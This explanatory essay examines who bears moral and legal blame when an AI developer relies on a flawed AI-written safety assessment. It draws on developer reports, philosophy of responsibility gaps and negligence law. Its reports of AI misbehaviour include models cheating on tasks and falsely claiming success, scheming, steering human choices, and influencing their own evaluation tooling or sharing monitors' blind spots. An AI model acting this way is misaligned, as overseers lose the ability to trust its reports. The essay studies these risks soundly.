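# Who Answers When an AI Developer Relies on a Flawed AI Safety Assessment

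## The decision to rely on an AI safety assessment, and who takes part in it

An AI safety assessment is a judgment of how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, together with the supporting evidence. Developers, the companies that build AI systems and decide whether to use or release them, make these assessments before releasing a new system to the public and, increasingly, before their own staff use it. The harms they look for include help with biological weapons, serious hacking, and AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them. By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of this work themselves. They built tests, summarized the results and monitored other AI systems in use.

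Suppose an AI system wrongly concludes that a new model is safe, the developer releases the model based on that conclusion, and people outside the company get hurt. The company might have to answer for the harm, or the executive who approved the release, the outside auditors who reviewed the evidence, or the regulator who allowed it, or possibly no one. The AI system that made the mistake can't be held legally responsible, since it owns nothing and no court can make it pay.

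An AI assessor is an AI system that produces a safety assessment or a substantial part of one. A developer relies on an AI assessor when it acts on the assessor's conclusion without establishing that conclusion independently. If the developer's own staff rerun the tests and get the same answer, the developer has used the assessor but not relied on it.

### Inside the company

Some assessments take the form of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to one. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The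 section includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which belongs to the model family being assessed.

Many developers commit in advance to a process like this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with a framework describing the tests and precautions they intend to apply as their models become more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its February model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the clearest account of how test results lead to a decision. Three specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote up their findings, and a separate internal team wrote a critique of that report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, and the chief executive received both documents and decided what level of protection the model required. Their decision is an example of a sign-off,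 which is a named person's recorded approval of a decision to use or release a system.

One question Anthropic had to answer was whether Opus 4.6 could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Benchmarks could not settle it, because the model had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had planned to use to rule this out. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

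In the same document, Anthropic admitted that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems. The company conceded that a misaligned model could in this way influence the tools that measure it, and that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand. It thought the risk small for Opus 4.6, because models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since the finding probably rests in part on tests that the model had helped to repair. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model, which offers some reassurance.

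*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development from people to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little direction. Its authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The paper divides handoff into work, review and decision-making, and finds that it has gone much further in some of these than in others.

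According to Anthropic's own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and in August 2026 it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure on September 17 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. Anthropic reported no measured part of the research in which Claude operated fully autonomously. More important for safety assessment, the Apollo paper reports that AI agents also generate the data and simulated environments for testing new models, and that they summarize, filter and analyze the results.

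Review is also becoming more automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agent activity as potentially harmful, or roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People therefore read about 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reviewing them at the usual rate would take about two years, though staff could presumably work faster.

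Those numbers do not show that dangerous behavior is slipping through. Most flags may be false alarms, and a good filter would send people exactly the 50 transcripts that matter. Human reviewers can also respond quickly to an alarm. In an incident that OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, disclosed in September, a person began looking three minutes after the monitor flagged the run, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. But it is hard to know how good the filter is. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human-review steps, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that an AI monitor may share blind spots with the agents it monitors.

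Hiring a few more people to read agents' output would not help much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A developer racing against others has a reason to reduce these waits by removing people from the process.

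People still made release decisions in late 2026. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents, but the evidence in the body of the paper supports a weaker claim. Decision-making is the least advanced part of this handoff, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and officers like Anthropic's still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anthropic has said it is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, but it has not said which ones.

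A person can approve something without really deciding it. In a trial cited in the Apollo paper, participants had an AI agent that secretly promoted one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. This is suggestive at most, because we can't tell from the figure how often they would have chosen it anyway. But a person can sign off at the end of a process that involved very little human judgment, and an executive who signs may be relying on an AI assessor through several layers of staff who relied on it first.

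### Outside the company

Companies sometimes correct their own safety verdicts. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for about 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone who relied on the February verdict during the intervening half year did so before the company corrected it.

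Outside auditors, who in this field mostly call themselves evaluators, are meant to catch such things sooner. Their access varies widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing.

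METR received much more information for its next review, including a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

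The auditor's better access did not extend to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the public knows what METR concluded but much less about why.

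In September 2026, leading AI developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. According to that paper, such testing could not have caught the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such evaluations itself, but its point about timing seems right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited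 Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definitive finding.

In the United States, regulators mostly receive documents. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks but, unlike a medicines agency with a new drug, do not require official approval before release. California also enacted a law in September 2026 on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check developers' work. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over AI. American regulators do not yet routinely approve particular systems, so a regulator's mistaken approval is for now mainly a future possibility.

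The last participant is the insurer, which agrees to cover some of the developer's losses in return for a premium. Insurers do not decide on releases, but they can refuse cover or charge more if they dislike how a developer makes its decisions. This gives them some influence before anything has gone wrong.

### Blame, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" can refer to moral responsibility, accountability or liability, which the rest of this discussion treats separately. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame for what they did, given what they knew and what they could have done instead. Accountability is an obligation to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm.

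Blame, legal liability and a duty to explain what happened can easily arise separately. A staff reviewer who doubted an assessment and kept quiet may deserve blame but owe the victims nothing in law. An executive who acted sensibly may still have to explain a bad outcome to the board, and may lose their job over it. A company can owe compensation even if no one who works there did anything wrong.

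Liability may be civil or criminal. In a civil case, an injured person, or sometimes a public authority, brings a claim, usually for money, against whoever allegedly caused the harm. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison.

The most common ground for a civil claim over an accident is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person or firm would have done in the circumstances. The claimant must also show that the failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was. American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives, for example.

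In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to prove that the claim is more likely than not to be true. This standard is called "the balance of probabilities", or "a preponderance of the evidence" in American usage. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder. The details vary between countries and American states.

### The case of Model N

Suppose a developer uses a working AI system, Model N, to assess the safety of Model N's successor. The assessment puts the chance that the successor will cause a serious accident in its first year at 0.1%. The true chance is 2%, because the successor has a flaw that the assessment missed.

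The developer could have paid for an independent human review. It would have cost $20 million, including the cost of the delay, and had a 60% chance of finding the flaw and preventing the accident. An executive approved the release without the review, and the accident cost people outside the company $5 billion.

The gap between the two probabilities is easy to miss because both are small. For a $5 billion loss, a 0.1% chance gives an expected loss of $5 million, and a 2% chance gives $100 million. The executive was looking at one-twentieth of the risk that the outsiders were bearing.

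The case stipulates that the true chance of an accident was 2%, but nobody in a real dispute would know that figure. A court would see an estimate of 0.1% followed by an accident, which alone would not prove the estimate wrong, since events with a one-in-a-thousand chance sometimes happen. A year without an accident would not have proved the estimate right either, because a system with a 2% chance of an accident in its first year gets through that year without one 98 times in 100. If the executive skips the review, then, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens and the company saves $20 million.

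## Deciding whether anyone is morally to blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The first is control, meaning the person could have acted differently and doing so could have prevented the harm. The second is knowledge, meaning the person knew what might happen or should have known. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who didn't read the label doesn't, because her ignorance was her own fault.

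In the Model N case, the executive clearly had some control. They could have delayed the release or paid $20 million for the human review, though it had a 40% chance of missing the flaw. Their knowledge is harder to judge. The executive believed Model N's estimate and did not know the flaw existed, but they knew that AI systems make mistakes and that this one was assessing its own successor.

The other people involved meet the conditions less fully. The engineers who trained Model N did not control the release, although an engineer who knew that Model N was bad at spotting this kind of flaw is to blame for not saying so. A staff reviewer with doubts has the knowledge but can do little except object. An outside auditor controls only their own opinion, which may be based on whatever evidence the developer chose to share. The release would not normally have needed approval from an American regulator.

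Most executives who made the same choice would get through the year without an accident, and they would deserve just as much blame for taking the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether the accident itself, which depends partly on luck, adds to the blame.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Some philosophers think that harms like this one can leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due but no person meets the conditions for it. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

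Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody specifies in detail what they will do. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights. Engineers can only infer what it has learned by testing it, and they can't see what it has failed to learn. Some systems also keep learning while in use. In one of his examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. If blame requires knowledge and control, and nobody has enough of either, then it is unjust to blame anyone. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, so he thinks it has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

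He also explains why human supervision won't close the gap. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Supervision also fails when a machine works too fast for people to follow or has better information than they do. These conditions describe the AI monitoring of agents at Anthropic fairly well.

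Still, parts of the argument don't apply well to AI assessors. A developer can freeze a model and test it at length on systems with known flaws, which nobody can do with an elevator that keeps adapting to its passengers. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their optimum doesn't guarantee against errors. But a decision to release an AI system depends largely on error rates. The executive needed to know only roughly how often Model N missed serious flaws, not which one it would miss.

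In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about war by ruling out the candidates for blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers never predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by deploying the weapon, much like an officer who orders long-range artillery fire, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because it makes sense to blame only something that could be punished, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He concludes that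 using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

Sparrow also gives an example much closer to the Model N case, in which a fighter pilot destroys a target based on an AI system's mistaken analysis of radar data. The pilot made the final decision, but Sparrow doubts that this settles who is to blame. The executive has a weaker excuse than the pilot, because the pilot has seconds to decide and must use whatever system is in the cockpit, while the executive could have waited and asked for a second opinion.

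An AI system might still have something to lose, even if it cannot suffer. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that under maritime law a court can seize and sell a ship whose owners are out of reach, and they suggest that courts could treat ownerless AI agents similarly. This might help some victims recover money. But Model N's owner is easy to find, and seizing the model would not establish who deserves blame.

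In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) separates compensation from punishment. He thinks the law can fill a gap in compensation fairly easily, for example by making companies pay regardless of fault. A retribution gap, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but no one is culpable, is harder to fill. Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that people punish mainly according to what an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. He also holds that a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

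Danaher fears that people who can't find anyone who deserves blame will choose a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. He considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops, but he is wary of the idea. As a warning, he cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for war crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

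So far "responsibility" has mostly meant blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is too narrow, and distinguish four gaps:

- A **culpability gap** is the absence of anyone who deserves blame, which is the gap that Matthias described.
- A **moral accountability gap** arises when people can't explain their decisions to one another. If someone asks the executive why the new model seemed safe, and the executive can only repeat Model N's figure, there is a gap of this kind even if the executive is also to blame.
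- A **public accountability gap** arises when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. A regulator that approved a model because of an AI assessment it could not inspect would be in this position.
- An **active responsibility gap** exists before anything goes wrong. The people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or they lack the ability or motivation to do it.

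AI assessors could easily widen the last of these, since a good assessor gives everyone else a reason to stop checking. This can happen even when the assessor makes the company safer overall.

### Doubts about the gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has clearly said when responsibility gaps occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted precisely, but she is still plainly to blame. A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or meant harm. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but that a machine's autonomy excuses, which he thinks they have not done.

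In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machines.

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would not matter much even if they occurred. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree, because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful. If Königs is right that only careful people have the excuse, this worry is much weaker in theory. In practice, though, outsiders often can't tell who was careful, and a careless developer can claim that its AI system behaved unforeseeably. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs that it makes no more sense to speak of a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved than of a calamity that bothers no one. That may be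 right about what the words mean, but it does not show that such gaps exist.

Another reply compares AI systems to bridges. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible and distribute it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know roughly which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while people still disagree about which are reasonable for AI. This is a good objection, and it is especially strong for AI assessors, which developers have been using for only a short time.

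### Tracing the blame to an earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink before driving, even if the driver could no longer steer by the time of the crash. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows the blame back to an earlier moment when the person had control and could see the danger. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) make a related argument against responsibility gaps in general. They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, its manufacturer or a regulator.

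With an AI assessor, the earlier choice is the choice to rely on it. The knowledge condition is easier to meet here than in most cases philosophers discuss. A soldier does not choose the army's weapons, and a car's owner can't study how its software fails. In the Model N case, the developer both chose and built the assessor. The developer could have measured how often Model N missed serious flaws, and it knew that some mistakes were inevitable. It could also have used the human review, but it saved that cost by leaving outsiders exposed to a much larger loss.

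The developer also had reason for doubt because Model N was probably prone to missing the flaws its successor would have. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of AI systems that write and test software, explains why. The chance that a flaw gets past a checker is the builder's average error rate multiplied by the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. People often leave out the covariance, but this works only if the builder and checker fail independently.

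Suppose that a developer leaves a serious flaw in 10% of its new models and that its assessor misses 10% of serious flaws. If the failures are unrelated, a flaw gets through in 1% of models. Now suppose that one model in ten is difficult and that both failure rates are 55% for difficult models and 5% for the rest. The averages are still 10%, but a flaw gets through in 3.25% of models, more than three times as many.

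Ghanem argues that AI systems tend to fail together in this way when they share training data, a model family or a vendor. He treats the full claim, which covers AI systems that build, defend and test software, as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly. But there is already evidence of shared errors when AI models judge other models, and Model N and its successor presumably have much in common.

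Tracing blame back to an earlier choice can lead us to blame too many people. Every driver knows that cars kill people, but we don't blame a sober and careful driver for an accident just because the driver chose to set out. So the executive is to blame only if, besides knowing that Model N might be wrong, the executive had reason to think that the chance of error was too high to leave unchecked, given what other people stood to lose. The executive would have a fairly good excuse if Model N had caught nearly all of several hundred flaws that the company had planted in similar systems. Without such a test, the excuse would be poor, since not knowing how good Model N was at finding flaws would itself be a kind of carelessness.

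### When every check would have passed

In a variant of the case, neither the $20 million review nor any other check a person could have made would have found the flaw before the release. Skipping the review was perhaps still careless, but it made no difference.

The executive still controlled the release. The company could have delayed it, given the model to fewer users or restricted what the model could do. Whether the executive is to blame for not doing so depends on what the company knew about the limits of its checks. If its researchers had warned that no available test could detect a whole class of dangerous flaws, the executive knowingly exposed outsiders to a risk that nobody could measure. That can be blameworthy even though the model passed every test. The benefits of release might justify some risk of this kind, but an executive who relies on that defense should at least have weighed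 them against the danger.

If nobody had given such a warning or had reason to suspect the problem, it is hard to see whom we could fairly blame. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm. This version of the Model N accident would be similar. It is the best candidate for a true responsibility gap, but the gap is narrow and would narrow further after the first such accident, because other developers could no longer say they had no reason to suspect such a flaw.

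Perhaps someone could volunteer to fill any responsibility gap that remains. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Kiener (2022) grants that gaps exist and asks whether people can bridge them at will. People can take on duties this way. An executive who promised to answer for a release owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps a resignation. But the promise does not change what the executive knew or could have done, so it probably cannot make a blameless person blameworthy. Similarly, parents who pay for a window their child broke meet an obligation without necessarily having done anything wrong.

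### Many hands and the company itself

Sometimes blame is hard to assign simply because many people contributed to a decision. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that bureaucracies and corporations can produce culpability gaps without machine learning.

A company could easily approve a safety case that all the officers voting on it think fails. Suppose the case depends on three claims, all of which must be true, and three officers vote on each claim. The first officer doubts only the first claim, the second only the second, and the third only the third. Every claim passes by two votes to one, and the company releases the model. If anyone had asked the officers about the safety case as a whole, all three would have said it fails.

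In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use examples with this structure to show that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. They argue that an organization can deserve blame in its own right if it faces a moral choice, can understand the reasons on either side and controls what it does. An AI developer seems to qualify because it can investigate its mistakes, change its procedures and turn down a profitable release. In the voting example, the company is at fault for using a procedure in which nobody considered the safety case as a whole.

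Blaming the company may not satisfy people. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers and chief executives punished, not just the banks fined. Vengeance is one reason for that reaction, but a good reason is that a company acts through people, and blaming only the company could protect those who made its worst decisions.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing responsibility within the military chain of command. A company could do something similar, with engineers answering for weaknesses they knew about and did not report, managers for the time and staff they allowed for checking, and the executive for the release. Danaher objects that spreading blame over a large team leaves each member with too little to match the harm. But a person's blame does not shrink just because others share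 it. If two people together push a stranger off a bridge, neither is only half to blame. The objection is stronger when each person made a small, innocent mistake, since many small faults may not add up to one grave wrong.

### The reviewer who cannot read everything

When many people are involved, it can be hard to tell who made the important decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger, that blame falls on the wrong person because that person is easy to find. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's makers and its reputation at the expense of someone who had little control over the system.

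Reviewers of AI output can easily become crumple zones. Suppose a company's reviewers, like Anthropic's, read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week out of 100,000, and a single flagged transcript would have revealed the flaw in the new model. If the filter chose at random, the reviewers would have a one in 2,000 chance of seeing that transcript. Even with a filter a hundred times better than chance, they would see it only one time in 20. After an accident, investigators who knew what to look for could find the transcript quickly, which would make it seem that a reviewer had missed it.

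Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability must rest with at least one person who has both decisive control over a system's outcomes and an informed understanding of them. This reviewer has neither, because the filter chose what the reviewer read and another AI system may have summarized it first. Ghanem points out that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

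The reviewer could still be to blame for other things, such as skimming the 50 transcripts or signing a statement that implied a much fuller review. Keeping quiet about an impossible workload might also be a fault, though a small one if everyone in the company already knew. Whoever decided that reading 50 transcripts a week was enough is probably more to blame. That person could have hired more reviewers, tested the filter or slowed the release, and could have worked out from the company's own figures how little the reviewers would see.

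## Judging whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI

In a negligence case, the claimants must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care. Duty is usually easier to show. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk.

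Purely financial losses are an exception. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts often dismiss claims for lost profits when the claimant has suffered no physical injury or damage, partly because such claims could multiply without limit. If Model N's successor brought down a payment network, and most of the $5 billion was other companies' lost sales, many victims might recover nothing, however careless the executive had been. Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the duty should extend to economic and emotional injuries when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. To keep this problem separate from the question of breach, suppose the Model N accident destroyed property and injured people.

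### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

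Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the right comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it would avert. In the Model N case, the human review cost $20 million and had a 60% chance of preventing a $5 billion accident. Whether skipping it was negligent depends on the chance of an accident:

| Chance of an accident | Expected loss averted by the review | Skipping the $20 million review |
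|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Model N's estimate) | $3 million | Looks reasonable |
| 0.67% (break-even) | $20 million | Could go either way |
| 2% (true risk) | $60 million | Negligent |

The claimants can't insist on the 2% figure, because nobody knew it at the time and the court must judge the developer by what a reasonable one would have done with the information the developer had or should have had. But the court doesn't have to accept 0.1% either. The outcome therefore depends on which estimate the developer was entitled to use.

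A reasonable developer could have paid for the review even if it thought Model N was probably right. Suppose it thought there was a 30% chance that Model N had missed a flaw like this one. The overall risk of an accident would then be 0.67% (70% of 0.1% plus 30% of 2%), which is the break-even point for the review. If a missed flaw carried a 10% chance of an accident instead of 2%, a 6% chance that Model N had missed one would be enough to justify the review.

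The burden can include losses to other people as well as the developer's own costs. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law partly because it accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. If delaying the release would have cost users another $50 million in benefits, the total burden would be $70 million, and skipping the review would pass the test even at the true risk. A developer who makes this argument should have evidence for it from before the release, because public benefits are easy to overstate after a lawsuit has begun.

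### When a developer may use the AI's estimate

No court has set out the conditions for relying on an AI assessor. But judges and juries have long had to decide whether someone should have trusted an instrument or an expert, and the same considerations suggest five facts that would help the developer:

- The company had tested Model N on known flaws. If Model N had caught all of 300 flaws that the company planted, its true miss rate would probably be below 1%, provided that real flaws resemble planted ones. That is a big proviso.
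- Model N was reasonably independent of the system it judged. This would be hard to argue about a model that was assessing its own successor.
- Model N had a good record. Accidents are too rare to supply one. A developer would need about 150 releases, each followed by a year without an accident, before it could confidently tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 2%. A useful record would have to come from more common events, such as smaller flaws that came to light after Model N had approved a system.
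- The company used Model N within the range in which it had tested it. A good record on weaker models is less reassuring if the successor can do things that those models could not, such as recognizing when it is being tested.
- Nobody had ignored contrary signs. If an engineer reported strange behavior or another test gave a worse result, the company investigated before the release.

Whether the assessor's miss rate is known probably matters most. If it is unknown, the executive can learn very little from an estimate of 0.1%, and a court could reasonably refuse to use that estimate in the Hand formula.

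### Warnings that the errors may be systematic

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a plan very similar to the Model N case. In that plan, each AI agent in a series helps assess whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessments could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage them.

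The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring whether a powerful model would do serious harm, since a developer can't safely give it the chance and watch what happens. The developer has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they reveal about the model's behavior elsewhere. Experts disagree on such questions, and there are no known correct answers to check against. An AI system trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

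Even if each study is sound, the developer can go wrong in combining them. Ten studies might each suggest that the new model is safe, with a 20% chance that any one of them is misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI assessors will make this problem worse because they tend to make the same mistakes, as Ghanem also argues, and because they can produce far more studies than people can check for common assumptions.

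Bowkis and colleagues argue mostly about what could happen and do not measure how often AI-written safety assessments are wrong. They cite developers' own findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Developers designed those tasks to provoke such behavior and have since released newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to Model N's error rate. They do suggest that when AI systems err about their own work, the errors often make the work look better than it is.

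Published warnings like this one affect what a developer could foresee. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a case about a lawyer's AI-written brief, Chief Judge Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks of unverified AI output had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so." She cited years of news stories, training sessions and scholarly articles, and a database of 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed invented material. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that misuse of AI models is easier to call foreseeable when many experts, and the developers themselves, have warned of it.

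The developer would reply that one theoretical paper is much weaker than 239 documented failures. Choi's account of reasonable care partly supports this reply, since he would not expect a reasonable AI developer to apply cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. But he also notes that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general nature of the harm, not the precise way it came about. A leading AI company in late 2026 could hardly claim surprise that an AI assessor had missed a flaw in a closely related model, since Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a version of the problem in its February system card.

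The developer was negligent only if the harm was foreseeable and a worthwhile precaution was available. The paper could help the defense on the second point. If AI-written assessments contain errors that survive extensive human checking, a human review might have much less than a 60% chance of finding the flaw. At the true risk of 2%, the $20 million review is worth buying only if that chance is at least 20%.

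But a developer who argues this way concedes that nobody could properly check its evidence, which makes it harder to justify choosing a full release over a limited one.

The claimants could also point to checks that take less work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people, each working about one day a week for three months, reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. One premise was that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers replied that severe harm often requires no stealth. For example, in 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders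 in 45 minutes.

That review took about four person-months and examined the argument rather than the model, so it might well have missed the flaw in Model N's successor. But a cheap check can be worthwhile even if its chance of success is low. If a review cost $500,000 and had a 10% chance of preventing the accident, it would break even at Model N's estimate of 0.1%. So accepting the AI's figure might excuse skipping the $20 million review, but not skipping every check.

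### Lawyers, doctors and pilots

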